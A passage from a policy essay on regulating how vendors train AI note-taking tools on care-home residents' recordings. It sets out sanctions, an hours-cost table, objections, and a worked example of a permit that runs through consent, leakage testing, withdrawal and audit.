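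Audits achieve little without sanctions. In *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished* (2022), the BMJ reported that NHS Digital's audits had repeatedly found organisations breaking their data-sharing agreements, with few consequences. European access bodies will be able to revoke permits, exclude a company for up to five years and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of these powers explicitly covers a model that a company has already trained. The FTC's settlements with WW and Everalbum required the companies to delete such models, and a regulator should be able to order the same for models trained on care recordings. Carers may depend on the tool by then, so care homes should have an earlier, approved version to go back to.

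The hours in the table are rough estimates for the care-home group's first year, with four rounds and two applications. They assume that five panel members spend six hours each on a full review, two members spend two hours each checking a round, and one engineer spends a week on leakage tests in each round.

| Requirement | Who would run it | Hours in the first year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
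| Trigger based on the model | Lawmakers, or the care provider by contract until the law changes | None | Norway has a broad trigger; applying it to data a vendor already holds is an inference |
| Independent review | A public panel, funded by a levy on all vendors | 76 | Exists for research and, from 2029, for European permits; voting seats for care recipients exist in RUDY |
| Separate permission | An adviser from outside the home | 200 | Lawrence and colleagues propose separating consent to recording from treatment forms; the separate question on training is an inference |
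| Rules for people without capacity | A research ethics committee and proxies | 20, plus someone to observe | Exists in England and Wales for research; extending it to product training is an inference |
| Limits on purpose, time and resale | The panel, through the permit | 10 | Rothstein and colleagues propose five-year limits; 12 months and the rule on resale are inferences |
| Leakage tests | A tester the panel appoints | 160 | TEHDAS2 proposes a privacy check for models from federated learning |
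| Withdrawal cut-off | The vendor, checked by the auditor | 16, plus computing | Inference |
| Public register | The panel | 5 | European law, from 2029, for permits; listing each round is an inference |
| Audit | An auditor the panel appoints | 40 | European law, for secure environments; checking training lists is an inference |
| Sanctions on the model | A regulator | None unless the vendor breaks the rules | FTC settlements; a general power for care data is an inference |

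The total is 527 hours, a little under a third of a full-time job. The yearly conversations about permission take the largest share, and any arrangement for asking people properly would require them.

### Objections

The vendor's engineers would probably object to the delay first. Under the European Health Data Space, a company could wait three months for a permit decision, three more for the holder to deliver the data, and two more for the access body to prepare it. TEHDAS2 advises holders to extract only the records that the permit covers. The whole process could take eight months, or 14 if everyone uses the extensions the regulation allows, so no vendor could train every quarter on those terms. A yearly permit with a short check before each training round would be much quicker after the first round, which would still be months late. Residents would lose little by waiting, because the existing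 tool would go on writing their notes. But if the tool developed a dangerous fault, such as inventing falls, the vendor should be able to return to the previous version the same day and get an urgent review of a correction within a week.

Small vendors have a stronger complaint because Abridge could spread the cost of tests and audits over more than 300 health systems, while a start-up with one customer would have to pay for them out of one contract. European countries may charge lower fees to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, and a levy based on revenue would work similarly. Exempting small companies from review would be a mistake, since ten people can train a model on a thousand people's conversations. A start-up can also sell a note-taking tool without training on its customers' recordings.

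Any rule that lets people refuse may leave some of them out of the data. While the European regulation was under negotiation, health and drug companies warned that an opt-out could cause "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. The requirements above go further, since they treat silence as a refusal. A model trained on the recordings of perhaps a quarter of the residents could well work worse for the others. If tests showed that, the panel could approve a small study of the group the model serves badly. If residents still refused in large numbers, the homes would have to accept a somewhat worse tool, which would also disadvantage some people who had agreed.

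A vendor might also move its training to a country with weaker rules. Care homes can't move, so the law could bind the care provider too, which would then need a permit to hand over recordings for training, wherever the vendor kept its servers. This would protect the provider's own residents, but not people in Ohio if the vendor trained on their recordings instead and sold the finished model in Ireland. Buyers could demand a certificate stating where the training data came from, and public buyers could refuse tools without one. An honest vendor could easily provide one, but a false certificate would be hard to detect from outside.

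### The care-home group's application

Suppose the care-home group is in a country that has adopted all ten requirements. In September the vendor applies to train its shared model every quarter on the recordings of all 1,000 residents, for use in any of its products, with no end date.

The panel refuses most of this. It requires a specific purpose in place of "any of its products", and the vendor chooses transcribing and drafting care notes. The panel excludes the 400 residents who lack capacity and invites a separate application for a study of 60 of them. It also excludes the dining rooms and lounges, where one person's agreement cannot cover everyone in earshot. A panel member who lives in a care home asks about bathrooms, which the application does not mention, and the panel excludes those too. The vendor may train the note-writing model on transcripts without names. It may train only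 the speech recognition model on audio, which has to stay in a secure environment.

In December the panel issues a one-year permit, starting with the April round. From January, an adviser talks to each of the 600 residents who can decide for themselves. If they answer as the NYU patients did when asked about sharing data with the company, 245 agree. The carers also choose, and software removes the speech of those who refuse. Six residents change their minds before the cut-off on 25 March, so the April training list, about seven months after the application, covers 239 people.

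The tester then finds that the April model, given the opening words of a story about a bakery, completes it with the flood and the son who played cricket. The panel refuses to release the model, and the homes keep using the old version. The vendor removes from the training data the passages that residents repeat often and rebuilds the model from its original base, and the new model passes the test in May.

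By the July round, five of the 239 residents have lost capacity. The vendor leaves out everything it recorded after that point and keeps their earlier recordings only if they specifically agreed to this. Four others have died, and their last answers still apply. In August a hospital chain offers to buy the model to write discharge letters. The panel refuses because no resident agreed to that use, but the vendor can ask about it in the next yearly conversations.

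In November the auditor takes a random sample of 300 recordings from the October training list. Four of them contain the voice of a woman who had said no. She had been visiting a neighbour's room, and the software had labelled her speech as the neighbour's. The adviser tells her what happened, and the panel adds the error to the public register. The vendor has to correct the labelling and rebuild the October version without her recordings by the end of the month. If the vendor had known about the mistake and trained anyway, the regulator could have ordered it to withdraw the October version from every customer immediately, and the homes would have gone back to the July version.
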